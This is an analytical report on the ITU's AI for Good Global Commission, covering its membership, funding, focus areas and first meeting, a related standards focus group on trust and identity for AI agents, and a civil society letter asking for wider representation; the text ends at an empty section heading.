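The ITU may not have needed a new resolution to create the commission. Its AI report cites several earlier resolutions that call for it to work on AI, and the secretariat may see the commission as another way to carry them out. An advisory body also needs less authority than a regulator. The drawback is that the member states have never publicly debated the commission's mandate, and a government that wants to change it will have to raise the matter itself.

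Kagame and Benioff serve "an initial term" as co-chairs, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*. The Overview does not give its length. Bogdan-Martin is "Permanent Vice-Chair", which presumably means that the position belongs to her office and the next head of the ITU would inherit it. ITU staff also provide the secretariat. UNESCO co-founded the Broadband Commission but has a smaller role in this one, where its director-general is an ordinary member.

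The AI for Good Global Commission's website states that "New Commissioners are set to join" but does not explain how the ITU chooses them. The Overview also has no rules on how the commissioners reach decisions, whether they can publish a dissent, or which financial interests they must disclose.

The General Assembly gave the Scientific Panel strict rules on nationality, affiliation and conflicts of interest. The commission arguably needs such rules less, because the chief executive of Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in chips. But if the commissioners recommend that governments spend more on AI infrastructure, readers will want to know who argued for it.

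### Who pays

The ITU has not published a budget for the commission. The nearest public figure is for AI for Good as a whole, the programme that includes the summit. In May 2026 the ITU Council gave the programme 1 million of the 11.44 million Swiss francs saved the previous year. The money is for 18 consultants and short-term project staff in 2026 and 2027, according to the Council's resolution, *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026). That is about 56,000 francs a person over two years, so most of the contracts must be short or part-time.

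An ITU paper with the same title, which set out the case for the resolution, lists these people's tasks, which include publicity, signing up sponsors, recruiting partners, supporting work on standards and advising developing countries. The list does not mention the commission, though some of these staff could work for it.

The Council also told Bogdan-Martin to report on the finances of AI for Good and "related externally funded initiatives" to the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, the meeting of all member states in November 2026. The report was to cover every voluntary and in-kind contribution and recommend how to sustain the programme. The commission would count as one of the related initiatives if its funding comes from outside the ITU.

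The ITU has good reason to look for outside money. The secretariat told the Council that most of the 2025 savings would not recur and that the agency faced financial pressure over the next few years. Outside organisations already sponsor the summit. The ITU (2026) published a list of 2025 contributors and amounts, including 20,000 francs from Innovate Australia.

A similar list for 2026 could show whether any commissioner's company has paid for the commission's work. There is no public evidence so far that one has. Such a payment would matter because a secretariat that depends on a company's money may hesitate to draft a recommendation the company dislikes.

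### The commission beside the other UN bodies

The ITU and its partners now run several AI processes with similar names and overlapping participants. They differ mainly in who created them and what they produce.

| Body | Creator | Members | Output | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good Global Commission | The ITU, with Kagame and Benioff, 2026 | 44 founding members, mostly company leaders, with politicians and heads of UN bodies | A planned call to action | None, though members can act on it themselves |
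| Scientific Panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity | A yearly summary report on the evidence | May inform policy but not prescribe it |
| Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly, 2025 | All UN member states, with other stakeholders taking part | A summary by the co-chairs | None |
| ITU standards work | ITU member states | Governments, companies, universities and other ITU members | More than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation | Voluntary unless a government writes them into law |

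None of the four can compel a company to do anything. The Panel's influence comes from its members' expertise, and the Dialogue's from the presence of nearly every government. The commission has neither, but many of its members run large organisations. Andy Jassy, a commissioner and Amazon's chief executive, can order the company to test a product for longer, while a scientist on the Panel can only advise it to. In the press release, the founders similarly described the commission as a link between those who build AI, those who use it at scale, those who make policy and those who represent communities.

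Standards are voluntary too, but companies can face market pressure to follow them. Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, told Stokel-Walker that standards give a company credibility and market access, and make it easier to finance. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. A state-backed Chinese institute leads the effort to build a testing system based on that standard. If customers start to ask for the results, developers may have to test their models even where no law requires it.

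As Stokel-Walker points out, whoever writes such benchmarks decides what counts as safe and trustworthy. Benchmarks could therefore give the commission's general advice practical effect. During the summit the ITU announced a focus group on AI agents, which will work on digital identity and holding agents to account, according to its closing press release (ITU). If the commissioners agreed on what a trustworthy agent must do, the group could work out the technical details and the commissioners' own companies could be the first to comply. The Overview does not provide for this handover, so it would depend on the ITU's staff and the companies' willingness.

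### The dispute over a body without binding power

Axios doubted from the start that the members could agree on anything concrete. Governments disagree widely on how to regulate AI, and many want digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own data, networks and technology. Axios wrote that a goal such as "responsible AI solutions" might be popular in Geneva but would be harder to put into practice in individual companies and in countries with different laws. It thought the commission might have the most success in bringing AI to people without internet access.

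The objection is partly right, because a phrase that suits both Singapore's digital minister and the head of ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, is likely to be vague. But unlike a negotiation between governments, the commission does not need every country's consent. A promise by eight companies to do the same thing would be useful even if the other commissioners had nothing to add.

On a summit panel about AI oversight, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, made the case for working without binding rules. He argued that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate, which leaves "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that apply to users wherever they live. Others at the summit were nearly as pessimistic. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 member states was "almost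 impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, thought it would be difficult to get a treaty before the next Global Dialogue in 2027.

Lamanauskas works for the agency that runs the commission, so he had an interest in lowering expectations for it. Still, few people in Geneva seem to have disputed his reading of the politics. His argument is an answer to anyone who would rather have a treaty now, but it does not show that the commission will achieve anything, because even the best available option may have no effect.

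Stokel-Walker's account of who holds power over AI is more useful. If company policies and a few countries' laws decide how most people experience AI, an advisory body should try to change those policies and laws. The commission is well placed to influence company policies because its members include several of the largest AI companies, but it is badly placed to influence laws because neither the American nor the Chinese government has joined. Stokel-Walker suggests that it could still make life harder for companies and states that want to go their own way. To do that, its members would first need to agree on a position specific enough for outsiders to notice when someone departs from it.

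## The 44 founding members

The founders wrote of "more than 40" members in Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), which lists 44 names below their statements. The Office of the President of Iceland's *No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence* (2026) also gives a total of 44. Twenty-seven of the members come from companies and investment firms.

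The table groups the members by kind and gives the offices they held in July 2026.

| Kind | Member | Office and organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Paul Kagame (co-chair) | President of Rwanda |
| Head of state | Alar Karis | President of Estonia |
| Head of state | Halla Tómasdóttir | President of Iceland |
| Minister | Zhaslan Madiyev | Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, Kazakhstan |
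| Minister | Emma Theofelus | Minister of Information and Communication Technology, Namibia |
| Minister | Bosun Tijani | Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, Nigeria |
| Minister | Josephine Teo | Minister for Digital Development and Information, Singapore |
| Minister | Cina Lawson | Minister of Public Sector Efficiency and Digital Transformation, Togo |
| International organisation | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (vice-chair) | Secretary-General, ITU |
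| International organisation | Lerato Dorothy Mataboge | Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, African Union |
| International organisation | Alexander De Croo | Administrator, UN Development Programme (UNDP) |
| International organisation | Khaled El-Enany | Director-General, UNESCO |
| International organisation | Daren Tang | Director General, World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) |
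| International organisation | Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala | Director-General, World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Company: AI developer | Andy Jassy | CEO and President, Amazon |
| Company: AI developer | Jack Clark | Co-founder and Head of Public Benefit, Anthropic |
| Company: AI developer | Aidan Gomez | Co-founder and CEO, Cohere |
| Company: AI developer | James Manyika | President for Research, Labs, Technology & Society, Google and Alphabet |
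| Company: AI developer | Brad Smith | Vice Chair and President, Microsoft |
| Company: AI developer | Ren Ito | Co-founder and Chairman, Sakana AI |
| Company: chips | Jensen Huang | Founder and CEO, Nvidia |
| Company: chips | Cristiano Amon | CEO and President, Qualcomm |
| Company: telecoms | Sunil Bharti Mittal | Founder and Chairman, Bharti Enterprises |
| Company: telecoms | Ralph Mupita | CEO and Group President, MTN Group |
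| Company: telecoms | Christel Heydemann | CEO, Orange |
| Company: telecoms | Mukesh Ambani | Chairman and Managing Director, Reliance Industries |
| Company: telecoms | Margherita Della Valle | Group CEO, Vodafone |
| Company: telecoms | Xu Ziyang | CEO and Executive Director, ZTE |
| Company: software and IT services | Marc Benioff (co-chair) | Chair, CEO and co-founder, Salesforce |
| Company: software and IT services | Julie Sweet | Chair and CEO, Accenture |
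| Company: software and IT services | will.i.am | Founder and CEO, FYI.AI |
| Company: user of AI | Denis Machuel | CEO, Adecco (recruitment) |
| Company: user of AI | Lakshmi N. Mittal | Executive Chairman, ArcelorMittal (steel) |
| Company: user of AI | Cécile Béliot | CEO, Bel (cheese and snacks) |
| Company: user of AI | Vishal Talwar | President, FedEx Dataworks, and Chief Digital and Information Officer, FedEx |
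| Company: user of AI | Anthony Tan | Co-founder and Group CEO, Grab (ride-hailing and delivery) |
| Company: user of AI | David Schwimmer | CEO, LSEG (the London Stock Exchange's owner) |
| Company: user of AI | Albert Bourla | CEO and Chairman, Pfizer |
| Company: user of AI | André Hoffmann | Vice Chairman, Roche |
| Company: investor | Lu Zhang | Founder and Managing Partner, Fusion Fund |
| Company: investor | Chamath Palihapitiya | Founder and CEO, Social Capital |
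| Trade association | Vivek Badrinath | Director-General, GSMA |
| Non-profit | Jesper Brodin | Chair, The B Team, and Senior Advisor, IKEA Foundation |
| Non-profit | Father Eric Salobir | President, Human Technology Foundation, and Expert to the Holy See |

The 44 founding members are three heads of state, five ministers, six officials of international organisations, 27 people from companies and investment firms, one from a trade association and two from non-profit bodies. Twelve are women. They hold seven of the 14 seats for governments and international organisations, but only five of the 27 company seats.

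### Borderline cases

Several members would fit in more than one group. Badrinath's GSMA represents mobile operators, and counting him with the company members would give business 28 seats. Mataboge holds a political post at the African Union and would be a ninth politician under a looser definition. will.i.am is best known as a musician, but the founders listed him as the head of his technology company.

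Brodin is the hardest to classify. The B Team, which he chairs, is a non-profit group, but its members are mostly business leaders, and he spent most of his career at IKEA. Salobir has a better claim to independence from business. He is a Dominican priest and former investment banker who founded the Human Technology Foundation in 2016, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — Father Eric Salobir*. The foundation is a think tank that helps governments and companies work through the ethics of digital technology, and its stated aims include human rights. The table lists Salobir under non-profits because he runs the foundation, though he also advises the Holy See.

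The founders announced that the members included "Heads of State and Government", but the list has no serving prime minister. De Croo was Belgium's prime minister until 2025 and now runs the UNDP. Of the three presidents on the list, only Kagame can set his country's AI policy, because Karis and Tómasdóttir hold largely ceremonial offices.

### The companies

Of the 27 companies, six develop AI models, two design chips, six are in telecoms, three sell software or IT services, eight mainly use AI in other industries, and two invest in start-ups. These categories are approximate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power to other developers. Reliance refines oil and runs shops, but it also owns India's largest mobile operator, and ZTE makes network equipment.

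The mix is much broader than on the Broadband Commission, where telecoms and satellite firms were the largest group. Orange and MTN have sat on both bodies. The AI commission has fewer heads of UN bodies, however: four, compared with ten. (The WTO is not part of the UN.)

Seventeen of the 27 company members are chief executives, but among the companies that build AI models, only Amazon and Cohere sent theirs. Sakana AI sent its chairman, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent senior figures who do not run the company. Jassy can commit Amazon himself, but Clark, Manyika and Smith would probably need their companies' approval for any promise.

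### Where the members come from

The table below groups members by region, using country for politicians and the location of their organisation's head office for everyone else. However, it groups the heads of the ITU, UNDP, UNESCO, WIPO and WTO by nationality, because the location of their offices in Geneva, New York and Paris is a poor guide to whom they might speak for.

| Region | By country or head office | Heads of worldwide bodies, by nationality | Total |
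|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Asia | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Europe | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| North America | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle East | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oceania | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 5 | 44 |

Two placements are debatable. Accenture counts as European because its head office is in Dublin, though many people think of it as American. Brodin counts as European through the IKEA Foundation, which is in the Netherlands.

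Africa's total matches the count in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026). Six of the eight clearly count as African: Kagame, the ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, the African Union's commissioner, and the head of MTN, a South African company. The total reaches eight only if it includes El-Enany, an Egyptian, and Okonjo-Iweala, a Nigerian, whose jobs at UNESCO and the WTO are to serve every member of those organizations. Counting everyone by origin would also add Google's Manyika, who comes from Zimbabwe.

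Eight seats give Africa roughly its share of the world's population. Asia has well over half of the world's people and also has eight.

Five of the nine politicians are from Africa, if Mataboge counts as a politician. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, Munga (2026) argues that this gives African members an opening to coordinate and shape the agenda. But only one of the 27 companies is African, and 21 have their head offices in North America or Europe. Most of the politicians therefore come from countries that buy AI from abroad, while most of the executives work for companies in the countries that sell it.

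### Who is missing

The American and Chinese governments have no seats, and neither does any institution of the European Union, which writes AI law for 27 countries. The six AI developers on the commission have their head offices in the United States, Canada and Japan, whose governments are not members. None of the eight countries with a politician on the commission belongs to the G20 group of large economies, though the African Union does.

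OpenAI and Meta are the most obvious companies missing from the commission. ZTE is the only Chinese member, so none of China's leading AI laboratories is included.

The commission also has no working academic. The Broadband Commission had two professors in 2025, and academics make up most of the Scientific Panel. Trade unions and consumer groups have no seats either. More than 45 organisations and experts asked for strong representation of civil society and academia, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

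The founders' press release gives no reason for any of these absences. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI, Meta and the American government declined invitations from the ITU or never received them.

The Saudi policymaker whom Axios expected to join would have been the only member from the Middle East.

### How the ITU chose them

The ITU has not published membership criteria, a call for candidates or a shortlist. It had recently helped to review candidates for the Scientific Panel, which used a more open procedure. Open applications would hardly suit a body of heads of state and chief executives, but the ITU could still explain what it was looking for.

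The record does not show that anyone bought a place on the commission, although some members had supported the ITU's work before. Microsoft and ZTE both helped to fund the Broadband Commission, and Microsoft was the platinum sponsor and "strategic partner" of the 2019 AI for Good Global Summit (ITU, 2019). PwC, Deloitte and the ACM, a society of computer scientists, also sponsored that summit, but none of them has a seat. Salesforce, which got a co-chair, was not among the 2019 sponsors.

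The ITU also changed its description of the membership. An early version of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* said the commission brought together leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". A later version left out civil society and added that new commissioners would widen the range of "stakeholder perspectives". The shorter list is more accurate, since only Brodin and Salobir come from non-profit bodies. The sentence about new commissioners was public by 9 July, when Tómasdóttir's office repeated it almost word for word, so the ITU planned from the commission's first days to expand it.

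It is also unclear whether a seat belongs to the person or to the office. This matters most for the five ministers, who could lose their posts in a reshuffle. If a minister's seat is personal, a government could lose its representative on the commission while its former minister stays on.

### What the company members stand to gain

Almost every question in the AI for Good Global Commission's Strategic Overview affects the income of some Commission members, though not always in the same way.

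The founding members may want different rules for AI agents. Salesforce sells a platform for agents, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell the models that run them, and Accenture helps companies install them. All of these firms would gain from a common way to identify agents, because a bank or hospital is more likely to buy an agent that other organisations' systems will recognise. They have less reason to welcome a rule that makes them pay when an agent places a wrong order or leaks a patient's records. FedEx, Pfizer and LSEG might want that rule, since they are more likely to bear the losses from such a mistake.

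The companies also differ over the concentration of computing power. Nvidia makes money by selling scarce chips, and the three big cloud companies by renting out machines that contain them. Cohere and Sakana AI are much smaller and need to buy or rent computing power. They would benefit if governments paid for shared computing centres, and so would Nvidia, which could sell the chips for them, but the big cloud companies might lose customers.

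Commercial and public interests overlap more on internet access. Munga notes that Vodafone and Orange, like MTN, have large operations in Africa. When a government subsidises rural networks, these companies gain customers as villagers get connected, and ZTE can sell the equipment. The interests may still conflict over how to expand access, because an operator has reason to prefer a subsidy or a tax cut to a new competitor, even if competition would bring prices down faster.

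Adecco has a more specific interest in "workforce readiness". It places workers with employers and sells training, so public money for retraining could bring it business. Machuel, its chief executive, also sees which jobs employers are trying to fill and could usefully discuss which training leads to work. The commission has no trade union to question whether retraining is enough.

These differences should make it harder for any one company to determine the commission's conclusions. A buyer can object when a seller tries to avoid responsibility, and a small developer can object when a large one defends its market. But on some questions nearly all 27 companies have the same interest. Sellers, buyers and investors all tend to gain when AI spreads quickly, and few would gain from a recommendation to wait. Workers who might lose their jobs and people harmed by faulty systems have more reason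 to ask for delay, but no member was chosen to represent them. Politicians would have to make that case, and several of them joined the commission to bring more AI to their countries.

### The case for including the companies

On 8 July, Kagame argued for including companies, saying, "Neither public sector nor private sector alone would deliver what is expected," according to allAfrica. Benioff said that only a multistakeholder dialogue could produce "some understanding of how to move things forward". In her speech to the summit, Tómasdóttir said, "No company can earn trust alone."

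One practical reason to agree with them is that companies know things about AI that governments do not. Developers run most of the safety tests on their own models, and companies that use AI learn things that never appear in a laboratory test, such as how often staff ignore a warning or accept a wrong answer. Talwar could tell the other commissioners what happened when FedEx put AI into its delivery network. But this advantage depends on members being candid, and the ITU has published no rule requiring them to share more than their companies already make public.

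Having companies on the commission also gives small countries access they rarely get. A regulator in Togo has little influence over how an American company tests its models, but Lawson, as a commissioner, can ask people at Google and Microsoft directly about their testing.

Munga also thinks the commission's large private membership could help raise private investment for Africa, including "blended" finance, in which public money takes on some of the risk to attract private investors. The African Development Bank puts the continent's yearly shortfall in infrastructure finance at $68 billion to $100 billion, and a proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund has not yet started. Africa has under 1% of the world's data centre capacity. But Munga warns that spreading AI through the firms that already dominate it could reproduce the concentration this effort is meant to reduce. If an American cloud company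 owned a data centre in Lagos, Nigerian developers would have more computing power, but the company would still set the price and terms of use.

These arguments justify giving companies seats, but they do not explain why companies need 27 of the 44. The best defence of that number is that a joint promise means more when many companies make it. A common testing rule for AI agents would matter more if Salesforce, Microsoft and Google all adopted it, and more still if FedEx and Pfizer refused to buy agents that failed the tests. If the members never make such promises, most of the company seats will have added little beyond what a few expert witnesses could have supplied.

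## The first meeting on 8 July and the planned work

The commission's work programme was on its website by 30 June, eight days before the members first met. *About the Commission* sets out three functions and three focus areas in a few hundred words. The ITU wrote there that the commission "has identified" its focus areas, but the 44 members had never met as a group and can hardly have chosen them together. ITU staff probably did most of the choosing, perhaps with help from the co-chairs.

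### Convene, examine, advocate

The commissioners meet once a year at the AI for Good Global Summit. The Broadband Commission met about as often, but its working groups kept working between meetings. The ITU has announced no such groups for the new commission. If all 44 members spoke at a two-hour meeting, each would have less than three minutes, so somebody will have to do the detailed work between meetings.

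"Examine" covers the study of how people, data, applications and AI agents fit together, which is the question that opens the Strategic Overview. The ITU has not promised a yearly report like *The State of Broadband*. The only hint of one is a website form that offers subscribers updates on "reports".

"Advocate" means issuing calls to action, which the ITU defines as "concise statements of shared priorities coupled with concrete initiatives". An initiative is concrete if outsiders can tell who will do what, by when, and who will pay for it. The ITU did not say how many calls to expect or whether every commissioner must support an initiative before it can go ahead.

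### AI Trust

Under AI Trust, the commissioners are to examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed to make AI development responsible without holding back innovation or weakening the economy. This is the part of the programme closest to regulation. "Sources" presumably means who should intervene: governments, standards bodies, the developers themselves, or customers who can refuse to buy. "Level" could mean how strict the intervention should be, or whether it should be national or international.

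The subtitle, "Promoting public trust through responsible AI", partly clarifies what the ITU means by trust. It presents public confidence as the goal and responsible development as the way to earn it. But confidence can fall when a company honestly reports its failures, so if the commissioners judged their work by opinion polls, they would have a reason to discourage such reports.

A concrete result would be an agreement on who does what for one kind of AI system. For AI agents that can spend money, the commissioners might agree that the developer tests every new version for fraud and overspending, that an outside laboratory repeats the tests, and that customers see the results before they buy. The developer would also report serious failures to a regulator within a week. Companies could begin the testing on their own, but a regulator would have to be ready to receive the reports. The ITU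 did not say which systems or risks the commissioners should take up first, or who would judge whether a developer had acted responsibly.

### AI Access

AI Access aims to close the "infrastructure and skills gap" so that AI spreads "rapidly and responsibly" around the world, with particular attention to developing countries. This is the most ambitious wording in the programme, but the ITU did not define the gap. Closing a gap in data centres requires buildings, chips and electricity, while closing a gap in use might require cheaper phones and better software in local languages. Bogdan-Martin described a gap in use in her keynote on 8 July, when she said that developed countries are adopting AI more than twice as fast as developing ones.

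The commissioners could build on the ITU's existing training in AI skills. Its AI Skills Coalition has 70 partners and offers more than 200 courses in 13 languages. The agency is also training thousands of students and teachers in AI and robotics with will.i.am and Google, beginning in five countries. Since will.i.am and Google's James Manyika are both commissioners, expanding this programme would be one of the easier things to arrange. The number of people who can do something new after a course would be a better measure of the training's value than the number of courses.

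On infrastructure, a concrete result might be a promise by Nvidia and a cloud company to provide universities in ten African countries with a stated number of computing hours a year, at a stated price, until 2030. The universities could then check whether they received the hours.

The ITU left electricity out of AI Access, although Bogdan-Martin warned the summit that AI's electricity use is on track to more than double by 2030. The ITU says its technical experts set up a separate group on AI and energy in October 2026.

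### AI Impact

Under AI Impact, the commissioners are to identify the global challenges "best addressed by AI" and then obtain commitments from governments and companies to bring solutions to large numbers of people quickly. This is the only focus area in which the ITU mentions commitments, so it is the most likely to produce a promise that outsiders can check.

Choosing the challenges will be difficult because some problems have better remedies than AI, such as more nurses or a paved road, and companies that sell AI have little reason to point this out. The ministers and the heads of UN agencies will mainly have to do so.

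A good commitment on health would cover treatment as well as software, as with the Indian eye-screening programme in the Scientific Panel's report. A health ministry and a company might agree to screen patients in 500 clinics, pay to treat those who need it, and publish the results after two years, including how many patients the system missed.

None of the three focus areas has a deadline, a numerical target, a budget or a person in charge. The Broadband Commission also started without targets, so the members may still add some. The ITU wrote that the commission will revisit its priorities as AI gains new capabilities. This is sensible, but without deadlines, the members could replace a priority before anyone had checked its results.

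### What the chairs said in public

Marc Benioff had told Axios that the first meeting would concentrate on areas where the group was "uniquely positioned to act together". The three topics he named match the focus areas, though he put infrastructure first and trust last. He also paired trust with safety, a word that appears in neither the Strategic Overview nor the focus areas.

The ITU (2026) says it has already run groups on AI in health, agriculture and disaster risk reduction. Of the four fields that Benioff named for AI Impact, only education would be largely new to the agency's technical experts.

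Kagame spoke at the summit on 8 July before joining his co-chair on stage. According to allAfrica, he told the audience that Africa will have the world's largest and fastest-growing workforce by 2050, and that young Africans are already building AI products that deserve investment. His speech was a case for AI Access in which Africans produce AI as well as buy it.

Bogdan-Martin then moderated a public conversation between the co-chairs. Kagame said that after so many years with the Broadband Commission he had thought he "needed to take a break", but that he considered the new task too important to turn down. Benioff said the commission was not a regulatory or rule-making body. "This is a conversation," he said. Both remarks come from KT Press' *‘I Thought I Needed a Break’*.

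Benioff was right about the powers, but the ITU had written in the Strategic Overview that the commission's purpose was "not simply to advance dialogue". Kagame agreed with the ITU later that day. According to his website, he said, "The objective isn't just to have a conversation," and asked for everything the members agreed on to lead to "tangible and practical outcomes". Umunota's *Kagame launches global AI commission* places these remarks at the opening of the commission's first session.

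Benioff may have been reassuring people who feared a new regulator, and his co-chair Kagame those who feared another body that would only talk. The difference between their descriptions still matters in practice, because a conversation takes only an executive's time, while a tangible outcome might require a company to change a product or spend money. The Office of the President of Iceland gave a third description, in which the commission's task includes making policy recommendations. The ITU had avoided the word "recommendations" in the Overview.

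Bogdan-Martin said on stage that the ambition was "not simply to advance AI adoption" but to make sure AI expands opportunity and strengthens trust. Yet two of the three focus areas are about speeding up adoption. Her keynote that morning was mostly about keeping people in control of AI agents. She mentioned the commission only near the end, when she cited it and the summit's community of more than 60,000 people as reasons for hope, and did not explain what it would do.

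### The meeting and its result

After the public conversation, the two co-chairs and Bogdan-Martin led the first meeting. No minutes or attendance list is public, and the ITU did not say whether outsiders could watch.

Public accounts place only four commissioners at the meeting: the three leaders and Halla Tómasdóttir, whose office reported that she attended. Brad Smith of Microsoft joined GZERO Media's panel *Can AI help solve global crises?* at the Geneva summit, and will.i.am took part in summit events throughout the week. Both could have attended the commission's meeting, but no public account confirms that they did. It would be useful to know which chief executives came in person, since they are the members who could commit their companies at the meeting.

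Kagame told the members that connectivity was "no longer the end goal" and that AI must not widen existing divisions. This was a change of emphasis from the founders' press release six days earlier, which had stressed the 2.2 billion people offline. In her speech to the summit that day, Tómasdóttir called for young people to help make AI policy. The Overview raises AI's effects on young people, but none of the focus areas mentions them.

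The ITU reported the meeting's outcome in one sentence on 10 July, saying that the commissioners had called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and real-world AI solutions, and had highlighted AI's potential to address global challenges. The table compares this with what the ITU and Benioff said before the meeting.

| Date | Source | Trust | Access | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 June | AI for Good Global Commission | "Promoting public trust" | "Building AI infrastructure, capacity, and readiness" | "Accelerating the use of AI to address global challenges" |
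| 1 July | Benioff, in Axios | "ensuring trust and safety" | "strengthening AI infrastructure" | "accelerating AI's impact" in four fields |
| 8 July, before the meeting | ITU | "strengthen trust" | "expand access" | "solve real-world challenges" |
| 10 July, after the meeting | ITU | "trust" | "equitable access" | "real-world AI solutions" |

The public record contains nothing new from the first meeting, and ITU staff could have written the last row before it began. The focus areas in the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* were the same on 19 August as on 30 June. The members may have had a frank discussion in private, and a first meeting is often mostly introductions.

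IISD presented the ITU's sentence as a call by the commission itself. No text of such a call is public. The sentence would also not meet the ITU's definition of a call to action, because it contains priorities but no initiatives.

Another ITU advisory group, the International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience, which deals with the cables that carry over 99% of the world's data traffic, did adopt a final report with recommendations that week. This shows that ITU advisers can agree on a text, though the comparison is a little unfair because that group had a much narrower subject and was holding its last meeting, whereas the commission had only just started.

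### The Focus Group on Agentic AI

The ITU made several other announcements that week, including three new partners for the AI Skills Coalition. The new Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI is the easiest to mistake for the commission's work, because it deals with trust and the ITU described it directly after the commission in its closing press release.

Study Group 17, the ITU's expert committee on security standards, created the group in June, before the founders announced the commission. The ITU announced the group on 9 July, the day after the commission met. Study Group 17's *Update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter dated 1 July to the engineers who write the internet's technical standards, already refers to the group's terms of reference.

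A focus group is a temporary body that does preliminary work for a standard. It can choose its own leaders, working methods and funding, and experts can join without belonging to the ITU. Its members agree on reports by consensus and pass them to the parent committee, which can use them to draft a formal standard. The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) says the ITU is starting "with a focus group rather than a rulebook".

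The group's terms of reference, published by the ITU, treat identity and trust as separate problems. Identity means knowing which agent is acting and for whom. Trust means deciding "whether, and under what conditions" to let it act, and reviewing that decision as the agent's behaviour changes.

Suppose that a hospital uses an agent to order supplies. Under the kind of system the group has in mind, an order might go through these steps:

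1. The supplier's computer checks the agent's digital certificate, much as a web browser checks a bank's website.
2. It checks a record of delegation, which might show that the hospital lets this agent spend up to €5,000 per order until Friday.
3. An order for €50,000 fails the check and goes to a member of the hospital's staff.
4. If the agent starts placing strange orders within its limit, monitoring software flags the change, and the hospital can withdraw its permission.
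5. A log of each step lets an investigator find out later who authorised what.

The group may study whether X.509, the existing standard for digital certificates, can be adapted to agents, and how the group's work would fit with the payment schemes that Mastercard and Visa are developing. It also plans to write criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents.

The commissioners could use these benchmarks to set targets for AI Trust. There is no agreed measure of trust in AI as a whole, but engineers can measure how often an agent exceeds its spending limit or ignores an order to stop. The commissioners' companies could also give the group records of real failures and test its drafts, Salesforce and Microsoft as sellers of agents and FedEx and Pfizer as buyers.

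However, the group cannot do the commission's job, because its terms of reference exclude "AI governance". They also exclude the protocols that agents use and the content of national digital IDs. The group has no mandate to settle who should pay when an agent with a valid certificate makes an expensive mistake, or whether agents should be barred from some decisions, such as a court sentence. The ITU gave these questions about the right "level and sources of intervention" to the commissioners.

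The consensus rule is another limit, because a large company that dislikes a demanding benchmark can delay it by refusing to agree. According to the ITU, membership is free and open to anyone from an ITU member country, so a consumer group with no seat on the commission could still take part by sending an expert. It would need someone with the time and technical knowledge to follow the work, and large companies can spare such people more easily.

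The ITU did not mention the commission in the focus group's launch announcement or terms of reference, but the two may share some participants. On 30 July, ITU-T Study Group 17 invited the GSMA, whose head is a commissioner, in its *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026). The focus group scheduled its first two meetings for Paris in November 2026 and Geneva in January 2027, which could give the commissioners early drafts to discuss at the 2027 summit.

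## The civil society letter and the months after the first meeting, July to December 2026

On 9 July, the day after the commissioners first met, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published an open letter to Doreen Bogdan-Martin. The signatories objected that the commission had almost no members from civil society or universities.

ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* lists 37 organisations and 11 individuals as signatories, though "Amaranta" and "ONG Amaranta Chile" may be the same organisation. The organisations include the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and data. More than half work mainly in Africa, Asia or Latin America. At least six are from Latin America, which has no founding member on the commission. The individuals include David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom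 of expression, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online at the London School of Economics.

The 5Rights Foundation also signed the letter. Its founder, Beeban Kidron, had a seat on the Broadband Commission. No children's rights group has a seat on the AI commission, even though the ITU wants the commissioners to consider how AI affects young people.

The signatories welcomed the commission and thanked the ITU for helping to include civil society in the Global Dialogue. Many of them were in Geneva that week, and they asked Bogdan-Martin for a meeting. They did not ask her to remove any company or delay the work.

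### The argument from the internet's history

In the signatories' view, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) established that governments and companies cannot solve the policy problems of fast-changing technology alone. They argued that the ITU, having looked after that principle for two decades, should apply it to its own commission. They also cited the principles of NETmundial, a 2014 conference on internet governance in Brazil, which call for "meaningful and accountable participation" by every group with a stake.

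The signatories were holding the ITU to its own description of the commission as "a high-level multistakeholder group". That description weakens an answer the ITU could give, that WSIS dealt with running the internet, whereas the commission only gives advice and a group of advisers doesn't need to mirror society.

The letter's signatories described the ITU as a guardian of the multistakeholder model, probably partly out of diplomacy. That description is more generous than the agency's record supports, since only governments vote there. Some proposals made before its November conference would have extended its role into internet architecture and identifiers, such as domain names, which engineering bodies and multistakeholder institutions now manage. The Internet Society, a non-profit group that supports those institutions, opposed the proposals, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year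 Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

The signatories' stronger argument was that civil society groups and academics are too often allowed to comment only after others have set the priorities. The ITU had already set the commission's priorities, and its three focus areas were online by 30 June. A campaigner who joined in 2027 would have to work within them unless the commissioners revised them.

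### Three requests

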